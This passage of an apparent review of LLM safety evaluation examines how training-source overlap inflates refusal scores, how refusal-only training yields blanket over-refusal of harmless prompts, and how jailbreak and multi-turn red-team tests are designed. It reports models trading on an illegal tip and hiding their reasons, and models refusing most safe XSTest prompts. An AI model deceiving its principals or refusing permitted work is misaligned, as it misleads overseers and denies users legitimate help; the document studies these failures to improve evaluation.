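| BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Both draw on Anthropic's crowdworker conversations | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | AdvBench | None | 23.3% | 0.0% |

No prompt from HEx-PHI or AdvBench was used in training, so Aliev and colleagues describe both as zero-shot tests. However, only AdvBench is a held-out source. Even AdvBench may be familiar to the underlying model, Llama 3, because it has been public since 2023 and Llama 3 came out in 2024. Before this fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of AdvBench prompts.

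Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from models recovering refusals they had already learned. Aliev and colleagues also tested a rival method that repairs a model by fine-tuning it on a single safety example. This reduced the average harmful-response rate on AdvBench from 23.3% to 0.4%, and one example can hardly have taught the model about every kind of harm in AdvBench. ClearHarm is a cleaner test because it appeared a year after Llama 3.

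Neither study found a lower score on the held-out source, but nearly every score was at the ceiling, which left little room for a gap. ClearHarm's requests are also blatant, and the untuned Llama 3 8B already handled 98.9% of them safely.

Gupta and colleagues trained a control copy on the same number of harmless prompts, which can serve as a reference model. The control gave harmful answers to 12.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 6.8% of the ClearHarm prompts. The gap between the two rates (ClearHarm minus WildJailbreak) is −6.0 percentage points for the control and −2.0 for the tuned model, so the inflation formula gives 4 points. But the tuning cut harmful answers about sixfold on WildJailbreak and more than fortyfold on ClearHarm, which suggests no inflation. Because the result depends on whether the comparison uses percentage points or ratios, it does not establish inflation.

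The control was trained on harmless prompts, so comparing it with the tuned model measures the effect of safety training in general. The strongest design would measure the advantage from WildJailbreak in particular by adding a third copy of the model, trained on the same number of jailbreaks from an unrelated source.

The judges in both studies share a source with the training data. Gupta and colleagues used the same three guard models to choose the training answers and to grade the tests, so a tuned model may have learned what those guards accept. Aliev and colleagues graded answers with the guard model that the BeaverTails team released. This link could raise scores on every test, and comparing test sources would not reveal it.

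*HyperSafe* also compares its system with Llama Guard 4, but the two systems' error rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to estimate inflation. Llama Guard 4's error rate is 53.6% on BeaverTails and 6.5% on AdvBench, against 0.1% and 0.0% for HyperSafe. But with no protection, the models that Llama Guard 4 would protect gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of the BeaverTails prompts on average. The 53.6% must therefore count every prompt that the guard let through, including those that led to harmless answers.

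### Refusal training on political prompts alone

In *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues went further and tested for transfer between unrelated subjects. They wanted a model that refuses to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answers factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 manipulative political requests and had Alibaba's Qwen3 8B answer each one with an added instruction to refuse. If it didn't refuse, they retried with stronger instructions. They then trained the model on the resulting refusals.

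After four passes through this data, the model refused 84.8% of new political prompts from the same generator, up from 9.5%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%. These benchmarks cover weapons, fraud, malware and other subjects unrelated to the political prompts. On harmful prompts alone, this would be the best transfer to unrelated sources in any of these studies.

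Over the same training, the model's refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. The model had learned to refuse nearly anything that looked sensitive, and López-Ávila and colleagues say the gain in safety cannot be separated from this rise.

Blanket refusal looks like transfer because it raises the score on harmful prompts from every source. Training data that contains only refusals encourages blanket refusal, since nothing penalises the model for refusing a harmless request.

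A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement such a habit could produce. Let $u$ be the harmful-response rate before training, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the over-refusal rates before and after. If the model simply became less willing to answer anything, harmful or not, its harmful-response rate would fall to

$$u_{\text{blanket}} = u \cdot \frac{1 - r_1}{1 - r_0}$$

For the political model, this gives $26.3\% \times 0.26/0.98$, or 7.0%, so the habit alone would account for 19 of the 26 points. The table applies the same formula to the WildJailbreak models, using their refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts as the over-refusal rate. The last three rows are for versions also trained on harmless prompts with helpful answers.

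| Model and training data | Over-refusal, before and after | Harmful answers before | Predicted from blanket refusal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, political | 2.0%, 74.0% | 26.3% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, WildJailbreak | 22.4%, 83.8% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WildJailbreak | 14.3%, 90.0% | 20.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, political plus harmless | 2.0%, 3.0% | 26.3% | 26.0% | 20.6% |
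| Llama 3 8B, WildJailbreak plus harmless | 22.4%, 49.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WildJailbreak plus harmless | 14.3%, 66.2% | 20.1% | 7.9% | 3.4% |

When Llama 3 8B was trained on jailbreaks alone, its measured improvement was almost exactly what blanket refusal would produce. The political model did better than blanket refusal would predict, but this is weak evidence that it understood harm. A model that refuses whatever sounds alarming would refuse the openly alarming requests in the harmful benchmarks more often than XSTest's prompts, which only sound dangerous.

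Adding harmless examples removed most of the political model's transfer. Two versions with different mixtures of harmless data had unsafe-answer rates of 20.6% and 19.0% on the three benchmarks, only 6 to 7 points better than the untrained model. They refused 3% and 9% of XSTest's safe prompts, respectively, and both still refused about three quarters of the political prompts. These figures are averages of two runs after twelve passes through the data, so they are not perfectly comparable with the headline result. But the refusals-only model barely changed between four and twelve passes, so the extra training does not explain the difference.

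Training on a broad range of harmful prompts did much better. ThinkSafe, the 2026 method that López-Ávila and colleagues built on, used the same Qwen3 8B and the same judges. It averaged 5.6% unsafe answers on the three benchmarks, with 1.2% over-refusal. The political models' unsafe-answer rate was about 14 points higher, as one would expect if models mostly learn to refuse the kinds of harm their training covered. Some of the gap could also be inflation, because nobody has traced whether ThinkSafe's training prompts share sources with the three benchmarks. ThinkSafe also filtered its training answers with Llama Guard 3, the guard model that graded the benchmarks.

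### A source effect on harmless prompts

*Safety for Whom?* contains one experiment close to the strongest design, though it concerns over-refusal. The researchers trained two copies of a model on the same political refusals and general harmless data. They also trained one copy on 5,000 harmless political requests that a language model had written as counterparts to the harmful ones. In one pair from the paper's test set, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful prompt is a request for a text condemning the agency's actions as malicious.

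López-Ávila and colleagues then tested both copies on 1,539 new counterparts, which they call out-of-distribution. These prompts came from applying the same pair-writing method to an earlier batch of political prompts, so this was a held-out-item test on familiar prompts. They used XSTest as the outside source.

| Model | Training | Harmless political prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
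|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Without the counterparts | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | With the counterparts | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Without the counterparts | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | With the counterparts | 28.7% | 19.2% |

False refusals fell by 48 and 53 points on the familiar source but did not fall on XSTest. A team that tested only on its own generator's prompts would have concluded that it had almost eliminated Qwen3's over-refusal. The experiment can't separate the effect of the generator's style from that of its subject, since few XSTest prompts are about political propaganda. The second copy also had extra data, whereas the ideal design would swap in an equal amount from another source. Still, the gap appeared in two models and is much larger than the maximum difference of 8 points that López-Ávila and colleagues saw between repeated runs on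 XSTest.

The extra data slightly reduced refusals of the harmful twins, from 90.6% to 87.8% for Qwen3 and from 85.3% to 81.0% for the DeepSeek model.

### When the published wording scores worse

Models can also score lower on familiar prompts. The insider-trading experiment in *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, published by the Aithos Foundation in January 2026, used a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues had released in November 2023. In their original study, GPT-4 often traded on the illegal tip and then hid its reasons. Aithos' fuller account, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, divides the 200 rewordings into four groups of 50, which were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer, and much longer than the original.

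The results differ greatly between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade, whatever the wording.
- Llama 2 broke the rule more often as prompts got longer, and the published wording did not stand out from others of its length.
- Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 did worst on the published wording and on rewordings of similar length.
- Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs on the published wording and at similar rates on rewordings close to it in length. On much shorter and much longer versions, it almost always refused.
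- Llama 3.3 did worst of all on the published wording, at more than 85%. Rewordings of similar or greater length also produced high rates, but these varied widely.

Llama 3.3 is the clearer case of a model failing more often on the published wording than on paraphrases. Qwen 3 does so only against paraphrases of a very different length, so the popular version of the finding needs a qualification.

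Aithos' idea is that newer models had seen the scenario in training, but Claude Haiku 3 shows a peak in the same place even though its training data ends before the scenario came out. Aithos suggests that the original combination of length, structure and framing is simply good at causing bad behaviour, which could equally explain the newer models' results. Researchers tend to publish a prompt of this kind because it made some model misbehave, and most rewordings of an unusually effective prompt will be less effective. Scheurer and colleagues also included a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter a text out of their training data, so the newer models may not have seen the scenario.

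Results also vary widely between wordings by chance. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier Aithos study of the same kind of scenario, found that surface changes alone could move three models from never breaking the law to breaking it in 70% to 88% of runs. One wording can therefore easily stand out for reasons unrelated to publication. The 100 runs per prompt measure each wording precisely, but there is only one published scenario, so the sample size for the effect of publication is one.

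In the ranking of designs, this is a matched comparison that holds meaning constant and deliberately varies length. A stronger version would add unpublished scenarios. For each one, the researchers could pick the wording that works best on an old model, then check whether newer models also fail most on that wording. If they do, publication is not the cause of those failures.

### Old and new tests in system cards

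Developers have been replacing or adding to their refusal tests as scores approach 100%. Their system cards are the main public source of scores for the strongest models, but the new tests nearly always differ from the old ones in both difficulty and wording.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports single-message tests and tests in which another Claude model plays a user over several turns, following a plan written by Anthropic's policy experts. For this release, Anthropic wrote new multi-turn child safety cases on topics such as sex tourism and trafficking.

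| Topic and model | Single message, harmless answers | Several turns, appropriate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.95% | 96% (±3) |
| Child safety, Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.91% | 99% (±2) |
| Suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.75% | 82% (±11) |
| Suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.56% | 86% (±10) |

The 18-point drop on self-harm does not measure inflation, because the test differs in other ways. The simulated users rephrase and escalate their requests after a refusal, which deliberately makes the test harder, and the grader applies a separate rubric to the whole conversation. The sample is also small, since a margin of 11 points around 82% corresponds to only about 50 conversations. The older model's similar drop suggests that difficulty is the main cause, but both models come from Anthropic and probably share tuning sources, so comparing them could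 not reveal an advantage they have in common.

A harder test can also produce a higher score. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of the standard harmful requests and 99.14% of the higher-difficulty ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% on the standard test. Almost all of the newer model's shortfall came from a new category, illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than a quarter of the time. If that category made up about one in twelve of the prompts, a 25% failure rate there would produce the entire 2.16% overall failure rate. The higher score on the harder test therefore reflects which categories each test contains, and neither score is much evidence of how the model handles prompts from an outside source.

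OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company introduced its Production Benchmarks because models had nearly saturated its earlier Standard tests. OpenAI based the new prompts on difficult real conversations that existing models were not yet handling well. This selection guarantees low scores for those models, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The card's main table gives only Production Benchmark scores, so readers can't use it to compare old and new scores.

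The same card describes a better test design for jailbreaks. OpenAI trains its models to resist jailbreak prompts written by other models, called attackers. In each of its fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Each test therefore includes a held-out source, and the gap in refusal rates between the two halves would show how much the model depends on the attackers it trained against. A pooled score hides that gap, since a refusal rate of 98% could mean 98% on both halves, or 100% on the familiar half and 96% on the other.

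OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused most of these prompts and that its two predecessors refused fewer, as it expected, because the attackers had written the prompts to beat the earlier models. The predecessors therefore cannot serve as reference models. The gap could also narrow without any generalisation if the held-out attacker learned its methods from the same material as the others, or if its prompts are weaker. Running both halves against another developer's model that OpenAI's attackers had never targeted would show whether they are equally hard.

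## What a held-out score supports about broad safety

People use refusal scores to support three different claims about a model, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses prompts like these | A sample of such prompts, with a margin of error | One distinct prompt |
| The model refuses harmful requests from sources its training did not use | Held-out-source tests on several unrelated sources | One source |
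| The model is safe against people who adapt to it | Repeated attacks by skilled people who change tactics after each refusal | One whole attack campaign |

A test on familiar prompts is evidence only about a model's safety on similar prompts, while a held-out-source test is also evidence about its safety on prompts from new sources. Neither is evidence about its safety with people who adapt their prompts when it refuses, because the tester fixes the prompts in advance.

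### Prompts like these

Even the narrowest claim can refer either to a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions or to its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this distinction. Accuracy on the population needs a wider margin of error because the benchmark is only a sample of it. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not across the population. The wider margin still doesn't account for questions from other sources, because the population includes only questions like the benchmark's own.

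The rarer a model's harmful answers are, the more prompts a test needs to detect them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the number needed when a model gives no harmful answers during the test. If the model's true harmful-response rate is 1%, the chance of a perfect score on $n$ independent prompts is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299 prompts. Reaching the same threshold takes about 3,000 prompts at a rate of 0.1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%. Kaur concludes that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough to detect harms at the 1% level.

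A held-out score supports a conclusion about broad safety only if the prompts are independent. If near-duplicates cut AdvBench's effective size to about 207 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in eight. Kaur gives a correction for repetition but still counts AdvBench as 520 prompts.

### People who adapt

If a model refuses 99% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 disguises has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attackers probably do better, because they learn from the refusals. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks. He warns that a classifier with a small gap may still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

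Kaur argues that such tests should be counted by campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, each chosen in light of the last answer, has run one trial. A failed campaign is informative only if the same campaign would usually succeed against an unsafe model. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If the rates are 90% and 85%, one failure cuts the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model that they know can produce the harmful output. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

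The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind, collect evidence from red teaming, involve third parties, and reassess as new jailbreaks appear. It lists tests on existing datasets as one of several kinds of evidence.

### Why sources matter more than prompts

Fomin's results show that even a large number of prompts can be a poor guide to performance on a new source. Recall on the six attack-only datasets, each left out of training in turn, was 90.8%, 42.8%, 98.9%, 71.4%, 79.4% and 55.8%.

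The classifiers caught 75.4% of the 23,120 prompts in the six datasets. Treating every prompt as an independent observation gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, but recall on each of the six datasets differs from 75.4% by more than that.

The better calculation treats each dataset as one observation. The six recalls have a mean $\bar{x}$ of 73.2% and a standard deviation $s$ of 21.2 points. A 95% prediction for one more source is

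$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of sources and $t$ is 2.57 for six sources. (It is larger than the usual 1.96 because six values give only a rough estimate of the spread.) The margin is 59 points, so the prediction runs from about 14% to the ceiling of 100%.

Even with a million prompts in each dataset, the prediction would be almost the same, because the number of prompts per dataset accounts for less than 1% of the variance between the six recalls.

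The formula assumes that recalls are normally distributed, which cannot be quite right because the upper end of the range is 132%. Repeating the calculation on the log-odds scale, which keeps every value between 0 and 100%, gives a range from about 4% to 99.8%. A cruder argument avoids assuming a normal distribution. If the seventh source is as likely as any other to be the worst of the seven, there is a one in seven chance that its recall is below 42.8%.

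Both arguments also rely on the six datasets being a random draw from all possible sources, but they are public datasets that Fomin picked. AdvBench and HarmBench are related, so there are fewer than six independent sources. Fomin adds that if the datasets share a methodology, testing on them understates the gap a classifier would show in real use.

The classifier's accuracy also varies widely between datasets of the same type, so the mixture of password games, injected emails and plain harmful requests doesn't fully explain the spread. Accuracy was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA, although both consist mostly of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes. Among jailbreak datasets, it was 78.6% on WildJailbreak and 55.8% on the multilingual set.

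More sources help, up to a point:

| Held-out sources tested | Margin for the next source if the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 21.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±25 | over 100 |
| 6 | ±14 | ±59 |
| 10 | ±12 | ±50 |
| 20 | ±11 | ±45 |

The margin hardly shrinks beyond about ten sources, because the rest of it comes from real differences between sources. Testers should therefore report both the lowest score and the average.

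Chat models may vary less than Fomin's classifiers, especially when their refusal rates are near 100%, but there is some evidence that the source matters for them too. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Among benchmarks that are supposed to measure refusal, the correlations between rankings varied widely and were often close to zero or negative, so a model that ranks high on one refusal test may rank low on another.

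Refusal may be several different skills, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are bad. The tests' design may also explain part of the disagreement, since a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings across the benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. Whatever the causes, one refusal benchmark is a poor substitute for the rest.

Kaur argues more abstractly that prompts from one source cannot show that a model is broadly safe. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to a type of request that is rare in the test but makes up most of real use. The model could get a perfect score on a test of any size and still fail most of the time in use. To rule this out, a tester needs evidence that links the test prompts to those in real use.

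Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic, as intended. Measuring how much they differ from real attacks would require a large public collection of them, and Kaur knows of none.

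### Reading small and large gaps

A model can have a small gap between its scores on familiar and new prompts and still do badly on both. A model that refuses 55% of familiar prompts and 55% of new ones has no gap, whereas one that refuses 98% and 86% has a 12-point gap but handles the new prompts far better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* recommends generalisation ability as the primary metric for guard models, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, a guard that missed about half of the harmful prompts. The held-out score, read together with over-refusal, is a better metric for a buyer. The gap is mainly useful for judging how far to distrust scores on familiar prompts.

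Even when the gap is large, the familiar score is useful for checking for regressions, meaning behaviour that gets worse after an update. If a model refuses 490 of 500 familiar prompts before an update and 475 after it, failures have risen from 10 to 25, more than chance would usually produce. Shared ancestry inflates both scores by about the same amount, so the drop is informative even if neither score is good evidence of behaviour on new sources. This works only if the update does not change the data from the tuning sources. Adding more of that data could raise the familiar score while refusals on prompts from other sources decline.

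*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) makes the same argument about a coding benchmark on which the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks. Small score differences between those systems do not reflect differences in ability, but a failure on a task that all recent systems solve deserves investigation. The benchmark still separates smaller and cheaper systems, which score between 87.2% and 97.5%.

Shared prompt sources normally raise a model's score, so a model that refuses only 60% of familiar prompts will probably not do well on new ones either. This may not hold if the familiar set is unusually hard, or for prompts like the published insider-trading scenario, on which some models did worse than on reworded versions.

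### The dispute over familiar benchmarks

MLCommons objects most strongly to public tests. It argues that when models train on a benchmark, their scores reflect memorisation instead of genuine risk management. MLCommons has a stake in this argument because it runs a competing private benchmark. "Memorisation" is also too strong a word, because HiveTraceLab's guard and Fomin's classifiers both kept most of their scores on prompts they had not trained on.

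In July 2026 NIST also announced AITE, a programme that tests AI models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. The programme starts with models that handle images and text. If it extended to harmful requests, datasets from unconnected teams could provide the variety of sources needed to support claims about prompts from new sources.

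Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, but defends them only for certain claims. If the question is whether a model's harmful-response rate is 1% or 0.5%, a perfect score on 520 independent prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same score multiplies those odds by only 1.3. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common harms.

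Public tests also have the advantage that anyone can rerun them and inspect the prompts. Truong and colleagues point out that a company that runs a private benchmark may also sell access or consulting to the developers it ranks, and outsiders cannot check whether it favours them. They propose keeping the prompts secret while publishing what the test measures, how it scores answers and the evidence that it works. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, adds that replacing a benchmark costs money and requires the field to adopt and standardise the new one.

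Developers still rely on public benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims state-of-the-art performance because Qwen3Guard scored highest on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. For the averages on Chinese and multilingual tests, the developers counted the guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe or as safe, whichever scored better on each benchmark. A buyer has to choose one rule before knowing which will do better, so those averages overstate the performance a buyer would get, even on prompts similar to those in the benchmarks.

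Much of this dispute is about which claim a score has to support. Kaur's calculation is sound for prompts like those in the test, and Kaur accepts that, without further evidence, it sets no bound on harm from other kinds of prompts. Critics are right that a score on familiar prompts cannot by itself support a claim about harmful requests in general. This is a reason not to quote the score alone, but only a weak reason to stop running the test.

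### A reporting statement

No official standard yet covers how to report refusal scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results. Kaur's detailed template includes the success of attacks from held-out families but has no entry for tuning sources.

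A useful statement needs eight entries, filled in here for an invented model:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Tuning sources | BeaverTails and WildJailbreak; the developer says this list is complete |
| Separation | New authors and new wording; the writers saw no prompts from either tuning source |
| Familiar score | Refused 490 of 500 harmful prompts (98%) |
| Held-out scores | Refused 258, 273, 237 and 264 of 300 harmful prompts per source (86%, 91%, 79%, 88%) |
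| Over-refusal | Refused 12% of the familiar prompts' harmless counterparts and 7% of the new prompts' |
| Number of held-out sources | Four |
| Interval | Mean 86%; 95% prediction for a fifth source from 68% to the ceiling |
| Date first used | 2 March 2026, after the model's training ended |

If the developer does not disclose its tuning sources, the first entry should be "unknown". The argument that the held-out prompts are separate from those sources then depends on who wrote the prompts and when.

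The entry for separation matters because "held-out" has several meanings. Kaur quotes the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew an answer worse than a fixed refusal. Readers cannot tell from "held-out" alone whether the 328 prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. They also cannot work out how often a user would get a bad answer, because the testers sampled five answers per prompt but the 4 refers to prompts, not answers. A statement should include the counts and what they count. In a review of nine model cards from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

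Over-refusal needs its own entry because readers cannot reliably infer it from the other scores. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on over-refusal, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relation between over-refusal and harmful answers. The studies used different models and tests, and Al Hasan and Biswas counted a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe even if the model did not refuse.

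The date lets readers judge whether the prompts are still new to a later model, since a set is no longer held out once its prompts leak or are used to guide development.

The data show that the invented Model M refused 98% of prompts from collections used in its safety training and 79% to 91% from four that were not, and that its rate on another new source could plausibly be as low as 68%. They do not support an advertising claim such as "Model M refuses 98% of harmful requests." They also do not show that the model is safe against misuse, because nobody in the test tried to adapt their requests to the model, or that 12 points of the 98% score are inflation, because the testers ran no reference model.
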